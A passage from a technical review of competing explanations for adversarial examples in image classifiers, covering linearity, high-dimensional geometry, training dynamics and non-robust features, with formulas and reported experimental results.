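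Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then examined why such directions exist. For many images, they computed the shortest perturbation that crosses the class boundary. This vector is perpendicular to the boundary where it crosses. In a linear classifier with two classes, all these vectors are parallel. In CaffeNet, a relative of AlexNet, they were not parallel, but most lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images. A random vector with an L2 length about 4% that of a typical image changed the label of 10% of images. A random vector of the same length from a 100-dimensional space fitted to the directions of the shortest perturbations changed the label of 38%, and the universal perturbation changed the label of 85%.

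The universal perturbations also pushed most images into a few dominant classes. A linear classifier would show a similar pattern, because adding a vector aligned with one class's weights raises that class's score by the same amount on every image.

Linearity explains only part of this. In a follow-up, *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (2017), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proved that small universal perturbations exist if class boundaries are flat near the images and the perpendiculars to those boundaries span few dimensions. In deep networks, the perpendiculars span too many dimensions for the theorem to guarantee perturbations as small as those the group had found. Curvature explains the missing part, because along some directions the boundary bends towards many different images at once, so a short step in such a direction crosses it. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*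 (2020), a review, reports that universal perturbations lie mostly within these shared curved directions. Direction therefore matters more than location, but partly because the boundaries near different images bend in the same way.

### The signal grows too

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin disputed the dot-product argument. The perturbation adds $\varepsilon m n$ to the output, but the original output $w^\top x$ is also a sum of $n$ terms. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the image gets larger, both quantities grow in proportion to $n$, so their ratio stays the same.

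They trained linear support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s at 28 by 28 pixels and again at 200 by 200, using interpolation to make the larger images. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. To get 99% of the test digits misclassified, they needed an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, an average change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Increasing the number of inputs by a factor of 51 had therefore not made the attack harder to see.

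They also built a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the whole right half grey, a change of 0.5 in each of its 5,000 pixels. A person would also see the result as halfway between the classes. Linearity and high dimension are therefore not enough on their own to produce adversarial examples. The outcome also depends on how well the weights line up with the differences between the classes.

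Another of Tanay and Griffin's objections is less convincing. They note that the perturbations that fool linear classifiers on MNIST are visible and look roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on ImageNet are faint and look like noise. This comparison changes both the data and the model. On MNIST alone, Szegedy and colleagues had found that perturbations of almost the same size fooled their most fragile linear classifier and their networks with hidden layers.

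Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, corrected the scaling in a different way. The formula $\varepsilon m n$ grows in proportion to $n$ only if the average weight $m$ stays fixed. In practice, programmers start training with random weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that a unit's output stays at about the same scale however many inputs it has. With $m = 1/\sqrt{n}$, the shift is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. For the image of 150,528 inputs, the weights are about 0.0026 and the shift is 2.7 rather than 10.5. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same square-root growth holds at the start of training for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers are connected.

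They tested whether the effect survives training by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256, copying pixels to fill the space, and training a similar convolutional network at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on image size. The L1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, grew in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$, and the networks became easier to attack. Stronger adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and eventually removed it.

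This seems to contradict the experiment with enlarged digits, since the larger images contain no new information in either case. A likely reason for the difference is that the network, unlike the support vector machine, keeps weights that vary between copies of the same pixel. A network begins training with many such random weights. They cancel out on real images, where the copies are equal, so training doesn't remove them. An attacker can change each copy separately, and then the weights no longer cancel. The support vector machine is trained with a penalty on large weights, which should remove them. If this is right, extra dimensions are harmful when training leaves the network sensitive to directions in which the data hardly vary.

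### Robust networks are more linear

If excessive linearity caused adversarial examples, less linear networks should resist them better. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this, and suggested that better optimisers might one day make such networks trainable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much the loss curves around CIFAR-10 images. On a network with ordinary training and perturbations limited to 4/255, one gradient sign step reduced accuracy to 38.0%, and twenty steps of projected gradient descent reduced it to 0.2%. If the loss were exactly linear, the extra steps would not have reduced accuracy further. After the same network was trained further on adversarial examples, the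 figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The more robust network was also more linear, and a single step was nearly as effective against it as twenty.

Some algebra shows why curvature can hurt. Suppose the loss must rise by $c$ before the answer changes, the gradient has length $g$, and the loss also curves upwards along the gradient at a rate $\nu$. The shortest successful perturbation then has length

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

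With $g = c = 1$, this length approaches 1 as $\nu$ approaches 0. It is 0.5 when $\nu = 4$ and 1/3 when $\nu = 12$. For the same starting slope, a loss that curves upwards reaches the threshold sooner than a linear one.

The group then trained networks to have low curvature, without adversarial examples, by penalising the change in the gradient over a short step. Against perturbations of size 8/255, a wide CIFAR-10 network reached 41.4% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for ordinary training and 45.8% for adversarial training. An attack that doesn't use gradients did no better than projected gradient descent, which is some evidence against gradient masking.

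Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, split the damage from a perturbation into two parts:

$$|L(x+\delta)-L(x)| \;\le\; |\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

The gradient term is how much the loss would change if it were linear, and $\gamma$ is the largest gap within the budget between the loss and its linear approximation. Networks that Qin and colleagues trained on one-step or two-step attacks had a $\gamma$ of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. With four or more steps, $\gamma$ fell to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. Penalising both terms during training gave 52.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.8% for adversarial training of the same architecture. On ImageNet at 4/255, it gave 47.0% compared with 39.7%, and training took about a fifth of the time.

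These experiments rule out the simple version of the claim, that networks would be safer if they were less linear. They don't contradict the dot-product argument, because a linear function can be steep or shallow, and only a steep one lets small changes to the input add up to a large change in the output. A penalty on $\gamma$ also makes the slope shallower, because a small $\gamma$ roughly limits the gradient term for the cross-entropy loss, as Qin and colleagues showed. A network trained with the $\gamma$ penalty alone still reached 44.5%.

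Both groups measured the loss, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had traced the logits. A classifier with perfectly linear logits can still have a sharply curved loss. Suppose the correct one of two classes leads by 10, and a perturbation lowers this lead by 20. The loss rises from almost zero to 10, but its gradient at the original image predicts a rise of only about 0.001. Qin's measure would therefore rate this classifier as extremely nonlinear. The gap between one step and twenty is better evidence that undefended networks have nonlinear logits, since with two classes and linear logits the sign of the gradient would be the same everywhere.

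Direct tests support the part of the explanation that concerns large gradients. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) found that an ordinary Swin-B, a vision transformer for ImageNet, had input gradients with an average L1 norm of 3,892, about a hundred times that of an adversarially trained version. They then trained a Swin-B on unmodified images only, with a penalty on this norm. Against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, it kept 51.6% accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training and 0% for ordinary training.

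The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with ReLUs but worked when smooth activations replaced the ReLUs. This is consistent with the two-part bound, under which a small gradient at the image protects the network only if the gradient stays small nearby.

The linear explanation is right that small aligned changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output, and the evidence still shows that adversarial examples fill broad regions and share directions across images and networks. But linearity does not hold up as the cause, because a linear classifier whose weights follow the visible difference between two classes can be robust, and the most robust networks are the most nearly linear around their data. The linear explanation also doesn't show why ordinary training makes a network's output change steeply in directions where a person sees no change.

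## Explanations from high-dimensional geometry and from training

Some researchers attribute a network's sensitivity to small changes to the geometry of high-dimensional space. They argue that, with any classifier, almost every image must lie close to a misclassified one. Others attribute the sensitivity to training, because the training images constrain a network in only some directions and gradient descent does little to make its output less sensitive in the others.

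### Rare errors that are close to everything

In many high-dimensional spaces, almost all points lie close to any region that contains a sizable fraction of them. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and the simplest example is a sphere.

The squared coordinates of a random point on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions sum to 1, so each coordinate is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size and roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and that standard deviation. For $n = 10{,}000$, the standard deviation is 0.01. If a classifier gets 1% of this sphere wrong and its errors form a cap around one pole, the errors are the points whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time, so the threshold is $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.023. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it is about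 0.023 from an error. Two random points on this sphere are about 1.41 apart, sixty times as far.

On an ordinary globe, a cap covering 1% of the surface reaches down only to a latitude of about 78 degrees. In 10,000 dimensions it reaches to within 1.4 degrees of the equator, where nearly all the surface is. A cap is the shape that keeps a region of given size farthest from the other points on average, so rearranging the errors can't increase that distance. Reducing the errors to one per million points only doubles it, to about 0.048.

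Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on a task where the true class of every point is known. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to classify which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it then made no errors on 20 million new ones. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving the point back onto its own sphere after every step so that its true class could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

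Geometry explains most of why errors lie so close to typical points. In 500 dimensions, if one point in ten million is misclassified, even the arrangement that keeps errors farthest away leaves one within about 0.23 of a typical point. Gilmer and colleagues trained three networks: a small ReLU network, an eight-layer ReLU network with 29 million parameters, and a network whose hidden units square their inputs. For all three, the distance to the nearest error was close to the maximum possible at their error rates.

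The squaring network shows how a model can be so accurate and still have errors nearby. After a rotation of the input, its class boundary is an ellipsoid, $\sum_i \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$, and it makes no errors if all 500 coefficients $\alpha_i$ lie between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. After training on a million points, well over half the coefficients were outside this range. The errors in the coefficients average out on a random point, which spreads its length over all 500 directions, but an attacker can choose a point with its length concentrated in a few directions whose coefficients are out of range.

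The argument applies only to classifiers that make some errors, and errors are avoidable on this task. Given unlimited training points, the squaring network got every coefficient right and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same data, based on a graph that links two points if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above $\sqrt{2}$. Random points on the inner sphere are almost exactly $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so nearly all of them have links. Points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, so they have none. A small perturbation doesn't change either pattern.

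### Bounds for every classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that covers perfect classifiers too. Images are points in the unit cube $[0,1]^n$. Each class has a probability density over the cube, with a maximum of $U$. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half the cube. Then, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

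the classifier either gets a random image of that class wrong or changes its answer somewhere within an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected a misprint in the exponent, and the formula here is their version.

The bound depends heavily on $U$. If a class fills the cube evenly, $U = 1$, and more than 99% of its images are vulnerable at $\varepsilon = 1$, the length of a change that turns one pixel from black to white. But such a class consists of pure noise. If a class of 28 by 28 images is instead confined to half the range of each pixel, $U = 2^{784}$, and the bound stays below zero until $\varepsilon$ is about 13, an average change of 0.47 per pixel, which people would see.

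Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, made a different assumption about the data. They supposed that a generative model turns a random normal vector with $d$ entries into an image, and that this model has a Lipschitz constant of $L$. If no class takes up more than half the images, then for any classifier the share of images with an adversarial example within distance $\eta$ is at least

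$$1 - \sqrt{\pi/2}\; e^{-\eta^2/(2L^2)}.$$

At $\eta = 2L$ this is 83%. With suitable scaling, a typical image has length $\sqrt{d}$, so the perturbation is small by comparison if $d$ is large and the generator is smooth. They also proved a version for transfer between two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images. The share of images for which a single perturbation of length $\eta$ changes both answers is at least the earlier bound minus $2\delta$.

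Both theorems apply to any way of dividing images into classes, including the way people do it. If the assumptions held for photographs with tiny values of $\varepsilon$ or $\eta$, tiny changes would also alter what people see. Fawzi and colleagues make this point and conclude that if human vision is robust, no smooth generative model with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images. This is a serious problem for the inevitability argument, because the definition of an adversarial example already assumes that people see no relevant difference.

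### What real images allow

Fawzi and colleagues computed their bound for CIFAR-10 using a generator with 100 random inputs. It implies that for at least a quarter of images, a perturbation with at most 10% of the image's norm can fool the classifier. In tests on actual networks, a perturbation of about 0.02% fooled an ordinary wide network on a quarter of the images. An adversarially trained network required 0.2%, which is still about fifty times smaller than the bound.

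Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, measured concentration directly from image collections. They looked for a region that holds a given share of the images and gains as few others as possible when expanded by the perturbation budget. A classifier whose errors filled exactly that region would be as robust as its error rate permits. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they found a region that held 14.2% of the test images before expansion and 29.2% after. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, with a similar clean error, misclassified about 53% under attack. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the gap was much smaller, with 8.3% of the images in the expanded region and an error of 10.7% under attack.

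So concentration alone doesn't explain the failures on CIFAR-10. But Mahloujifar and colleagues showed only that such a region exists, and a learning algorithm may never produce a classifier whose errors fall in it. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, point out that the calculation ignores the labels. In a simple model with two normally distributed classes, the error region that allows the most robustness lies on the far side of one class, among inputs that any sensible classifier gets right. Real networks tend to fail on images whose labels people disagree about. When they required the error region to contain similarly ambiguous images, the highest achievable robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. Some of the gap may therefore come from images that are hard to label.

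Another way to test whether adversarial examples are inevitable is to measure how close together the classes are. Two images of different classes cannot both be robustly classified if they are within twice the perturbation budget of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) computed the smallest L-infinity distance between training images of different classes.

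| Images | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The figures for the last two collections leave out a few duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues proved that if every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that no perturbation of length up to $r$ can fool. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. A perturbation of length up to $r$ changes each distance by at most $r$, so the original class remains at least as near as any other.

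This result refutes the idea that the usual budgets make robustness impossible on these images, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone can learn a robust classifier. The proof uses the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a few of them. The separation condition is also easy to meet, because two CIFAR-10 images count as 0.212 apart if a single colour value differs by that much.

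More recent work compares the volume that real classes fill with what the theorems assume. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class packs most of its images into a very small volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for this by fitting a box around each class's images, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. The volume of the box was about $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With values this large, the formula of Shafahi and colleagues gives a probability below zero, so it implies nothing about these images. The estimates are rough because the group had only 300 seed photographs per class and made 100 altered copies of each to fill out the box.

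Yet the same group found that attacks do get easier as resolution rises. They trained 192 networks on images from three collections, at sizes from 64 to 400 pixels a side. The average squared change per pixel needed to fool the networks on 90% of images fell as image size increased. They did not settle whether the cause is the data or the networks.

Shafahi and colleagues had already found evidence that training is responsible. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged relative to the size of the image. When each side doubles, the L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the best classifier doubles, and so does the norm of the image. Networks with ordinary training still became much more fragile on the larger digits. Adversarially trained networks matched the theory, tolerating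 perturbations with about twice the norm each time the side doubled. The group also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 images, which have nearly the same dimension. The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable with either kind of training, so dimension alone can't explain the difference.

### Networks with random weights

Networks have adversarial examples even before training, as the proofs for random weights showed. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is easiest to work out for a linear classifier whose $d$ weights come from a standard normal distribution. Its output on an input $x$ is typically about $\|x\|$ in size, and its weight vector has length about $\sqrt{d}$. The distance is the size of the output divided by the length of the weight vector, or about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is about $\|x\|/388$.

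Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell_2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that nearly the same distance is enough to change the output of random ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each narrower than the one before. Following the gradient in tiny steps finds the perturbation. Bartlett and colleagues then greatly relaxed the width condition, and Montanari and Wu removed it in their work on general activations.

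Those proofs cover only fully connected layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so it contains much less randomness. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, dealt with this by applying the same rotation to the vector of $d$ channel values at every position of the input. Random weights have no preferred direction, so rotating the input is equivalent to drawing a new network from the same distribution. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that $\sigma(-x) = -\sigma(x)$, each sign of the output occurs for at least half of all rotations. Rotations in many dimensions are concentrated in the same way as points on a sphere, so nearly every rotation is close to one that gives the opposite sign, and a slight rotation of the input is enough to flip the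 answer.

The resulting perturbation is at most about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ for a typical network. Daniely proved a similar result for ReLU networks of fixed depth. But $d$ here counts only the channels at one position, and a colour photograph has three, so the bound doesn't guarantee a small perturbation for a photograph. The proof also doesn't show how to find one.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, improved on both points. They proved that a single gradient step flips the answer with probability at least 95%, at a distance of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts all the inputs at all positions. Their proof assumes a fixed number of layers and smooth activations, which excludes the ReLU. It also assumes that every layer, including the input, has enough channels relative to the logarithm of the number of positions.

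These results all concern untrained networks. They show that such networks are normally sensitive to small perturbations, so a trained network will be robust only if training removes that sensitivity.

### Directions the training images don't use

Training can leave much of it in place because the images don't vary in every direction. Suppose that two classes have their centres at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ and that the second coordinate of every image is 0. The boundary $x_1 + t x_2 = 0$ separates them equally well for any $t$, but its distance from either centre is $1/\sqrt{1+t^2}$, which is 1 when $t = 0$ and about 0.1 when $t = 10$. In the second case, an attacker can cross the boundary with a small change that is almost entirely in the second coordinate.

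Tanay and Griffin, who had disputed the dot-product argument, argued instead that adversarial examples exist when the class boundary tilts towards the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. Such a tilt barely reduces accuracy and can even correct a few training errors. Weight decay should reduce the tilt, since a tilted boundary requires larger weights. This is consistent with the results of Szegedy and colleagues, whose linear classifiers became harder to fool as weight decay increased.

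Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel extended the idea to deep networks in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021). They assume that natural images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. In their account, training first pulls the class boundary close to this surface everywhere, then pushes shallow dimples into the boundary to put each training image on the correct side. A short step off the surface crosses a dimple and reaches the wrong class. Such a step doesn't resemble a change towards another class, which would explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. On this view, adversarial training mainly makes the dimples deeper.

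For a simple case, there is a proof. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, assume that all training inputs lie in a flat subspace $P$. A hidden unit with weights $w$ depends on an input $x_i$ only through $w^\top x_i$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_i c_i\, x_i,$$

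where each $c_i$ is a number. Every $x_i$ lies in $P$, so the gradient does too. Gradient descent therefore never changes the part of $w$ that is perpendicular to $P$, and this part keeps its random starting value however long training goes on.

In those directions, the trained network is as sensitive as a random one. Melamed and colleagues proved that its output has a large gradient perpendicular to $P$ and that a small step in that direction can flip the answer. If the unused directions are a fixed share of all directions, the length of the step needed depends on the size of the output and not on the number of entries in the input, while a typical input gets longer as its number of entries grows. They also proved that smaller starting weights or an L2 penalty on the weights makes the network more robust in these directions. The penalty shrinks every part of $w$ at each step, and fitting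 the data never increases the perpendicular part.

This fits the fragility of ordinary networks on enlarged images, where the copies of each pixel are identical in every training image. But a typical CIFAR-10 network is trained with some weight decay and still has no robust accuracy at 8/255, so leftover random weights can't be the full explanation. Photographs also vary a little in nearly every direction, so they don't lie exactly in a flat subspace, and the proof doesn't cover directions with small variation.

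Fawzi and colleagues compared ordinary perturbations with ones that had to produce another image from their generator. The restricted perturbations had to be about 30 times longer to fool the wide CIFAR-10 network. Adversarial training made the network ten times as robust to ordinary perturbations but only 1.4 times as robust to restricted ones. Both findings suggest that most of the easy attacks leave the surface of natural images, though a generator with 100 random inputs describes that surface only crudely. Leaving the surface isn't essential, however, because Gilmer and colleagues' attack on the concentric spheres never left the surface of its data and still found errors close to typical points.

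### Which solution gradient descent finds

Many settings of the weights fit the same training data, and a training algorithm tends towards some of them more than others. Researchers call this implicit bias. In the concentric-spheres task, Gilmer and colleagues started their squaring network from weights with which it made no errors. Training lowered its average loss, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

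In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022), Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved that this can happen systematically. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that, once such a network fits its data, its weights tend towards a solution of a margin problem, which is to keep the weights as small as possible while giving every training example an output of at least 1 on the correct side. This margin is measured relative to the size of the weights, so it doesn't guarantee that the boundary is far from the inputs.

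In their setting, the $m$ training inputs have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another. Some networks classify all of them correctly and resist any perturbation up to a constant fraction of $\sqrt{d}$. But every network that satisfies the conditions for a solution of the margin problem fails under perturbations of size about $\sqrt{d/m}$. With 100 training inputs, that is a tenth of an input's length, up to a constant factor.

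The perturbation is a small multiple of the sum of all positive examples minus the sum of all negative ones, added or subtracted depending on the class under attack. The hidden units respond to many training examples at once, so the effects of the $m$ terms add up and each term needs a coefficient of only about $1/m$. Since the inputs are nearly perpendicular, the length of the sum grows only as $\sqrt{m}$. The perturbation's length is therefore about $\sqrt{m}\cdot\sqrt{d}/m = \sqrt{d/m}$. This is the same dot-product argument, with training examples in place of pixels, and it explains why one perturbation can work on every input.

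Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, proved a similar result for inputs that form $k$ clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. The implicit bias of training leads to networks that classify new inputs well, even if they have far more parameters than they need. The same bias makes these networks vulnerable to perturbations of about $\sqrt{d/k}$, although networks exist that resist perturbations of about $\sqrt{d}$.

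These are the clearest proofs that training, rather than the data, can cause adversarial examples, but they cover only two-layer networks on very tidy data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so the images can't all be nearly perpendicular. Nobody knows whether photographs resemble a small number of perpendicular clusters closely enough for the later result to apply.

### More data or more parameters

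Even an ideal training method might not find a robust classifier from too few examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and inputs $x = y\theta$ plus random noise. The vector $\theta$ has $d$ entries of typical size 1, and the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about $d^{1/4}$, times a small constant. A single training example is enough to classify 99% of new inputs correctly. To resist L-infinity perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples

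$$n \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}.$$

A rough calculation that ignores constants shows where the $\sqrt{d}$ comes from. Suppose the weights of a linear classifier are the one training example multiplied by its label. Each weight is mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$, but the signal adds up to about $d$ over all the entries. An attacker who moves every entry by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by about $\varepsilon\, d \cdot d^{1/4}$, which exceeds $d$ once $\varepsilon$ is larger than $d^{-1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples divides the noise in the weights by $\sqrt{n}$, so the attacker's shift falls below $d$ when $n$ exceeds $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

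How much extra data robustness requires depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose entries can take only two values. Rounding each entry to the nearer value before classifying removes the perturbation, so one example is again enough. MNIST pixels, nearly all black or white, come close to this case, which may be why robustness on MNIST has been much easier to achieve.

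*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves a more extreme separation. It constructs a family of problems in which the sign of one input coordinate always gives the correct label, so a linear classifier with perfect clean accuracy is easy to learn. Each problem also has a perfectly robust classifier, but learning it takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the dimension. These problems are artificial, but limited data also seem to be part of the difficulty in practice. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between robust accuracy on training and test images for adversarial training and two related methods, and larger adversarial training runs with extra data have raised robust accuracy.

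Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, derived a lower bound on the number of parameters. Suppose a model with $p$ parameters fits $n$ training examples in $d$ dimensions, and fits them more closely than the random noise in their labels should allow. If the inputs are concentrated in the way that points on a sphere are, its Lipschitz constant must satisfy, up to constants and logarithms,

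$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The argument starts with one fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$. On concentrated inputs, its output typically varies by only about $L/\sqrt{d}$, so its chance of matching $n$ noisy labels is only about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the labels only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the bound. A smooth fit, with $L$ around 1, therefore needs about $nd$ parameters, whereas $n$ are normally enough just to fit the data.

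For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, so the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant is only about 2, ignoring the unknown constants. That is far too small to explain why such a network has no robust accuracy after ordinary training. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, $nd$ is about 190 billion, although the relevant dimension of photographs is probably much lower than the number of inputs. The adversarially trained Swin-B of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues is fairly robust with only about 88 million parameters. This is consistent with the law, which applies only to models that fit the noise in their training labels and bounds the steepest slope anywhere rather than the slope near typical images. A model with fewer than $nd$ parameters can't fit noisy data smoothly, but the proof doesn't show that a larger model will be smooth.

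## The explanation from predictive features that people cannot see

Andrew Ilyas and five colleagues at MIT argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that much of a network's sensitivity to invisible changes comes from correct learning. In their view, photographs contain patterns that people don't notice but that predict the labels of new images. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, including these. An attacker can then change the network's answer by reversing one of these patterns with a small perturbation. Most explanations based on geometry or training instead treat the sensitivity as a fault, caused by leftover random weights, overfitting or too little data.

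### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each image:

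$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive average correlation with the label, but small perturbations can make that correlation negative. Ordinary training only measures how well features predict the labels of unmodified images, so it doesn't distinguish between robust and non-robust ones. Adversarial training measures the loss on perturbed images, which penalises reliance on non-robust features.

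A small example shows why an accurate classifier would use a fragile feature. Suppose an input has two coordinates with independent, normal noise. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ in the first class and $-0.1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first coordinate alone gives the right class 84% of the time, and the second alone 98%. The most accurate classifier weights each coordinate by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. It is right 99% of the time, but a typical input is only 0.125 from its boundary. If the classifier ignored the second coordinate, a typical input would be 1 from the boundary.

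Ilyas and colleagues analysed this kind of problem and proved that adversarial training acts as if every coordinate had extra variance, which reduces the relative weight of coordinates that vary little. Tanay and Griffin had also attributed adversarial examples to steep responses in directions where the data hardly vary, but they thought overfitting caused the steepness, whereas in this problem the steep direction is the best predictor available.

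### Removing the fragile patterns from the training images

To test this explanation, the group tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and treated the activations in its last hidden layer as the features it uses. For each training image $x$, they picked another training image at random and adjusted it over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until these activations nearly matched those of $x$. They gave the resulting image the same label as $x$. Features that the robust network ignores should stay close to their values in the random starting image, so they should no longer predict the label.

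They then trained a new network on these "robustified" images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one.

| Training method and images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
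| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget, so ordinary training doesn't always produce a fragile network. The result also held when the network trained on these images had a different architecture from the network used to make them. But at the larger budget, the network trained on these images had less than a third of the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy.

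Li, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). At an L2 budget of 0.5, they measured robust accuracy of about 19%, close to the original figure. Under an L-infinity budget of 4/255, which allows changes with an L2 length of up to 0.87, they measured 12.4% in one case, so the robustness is real but limited.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

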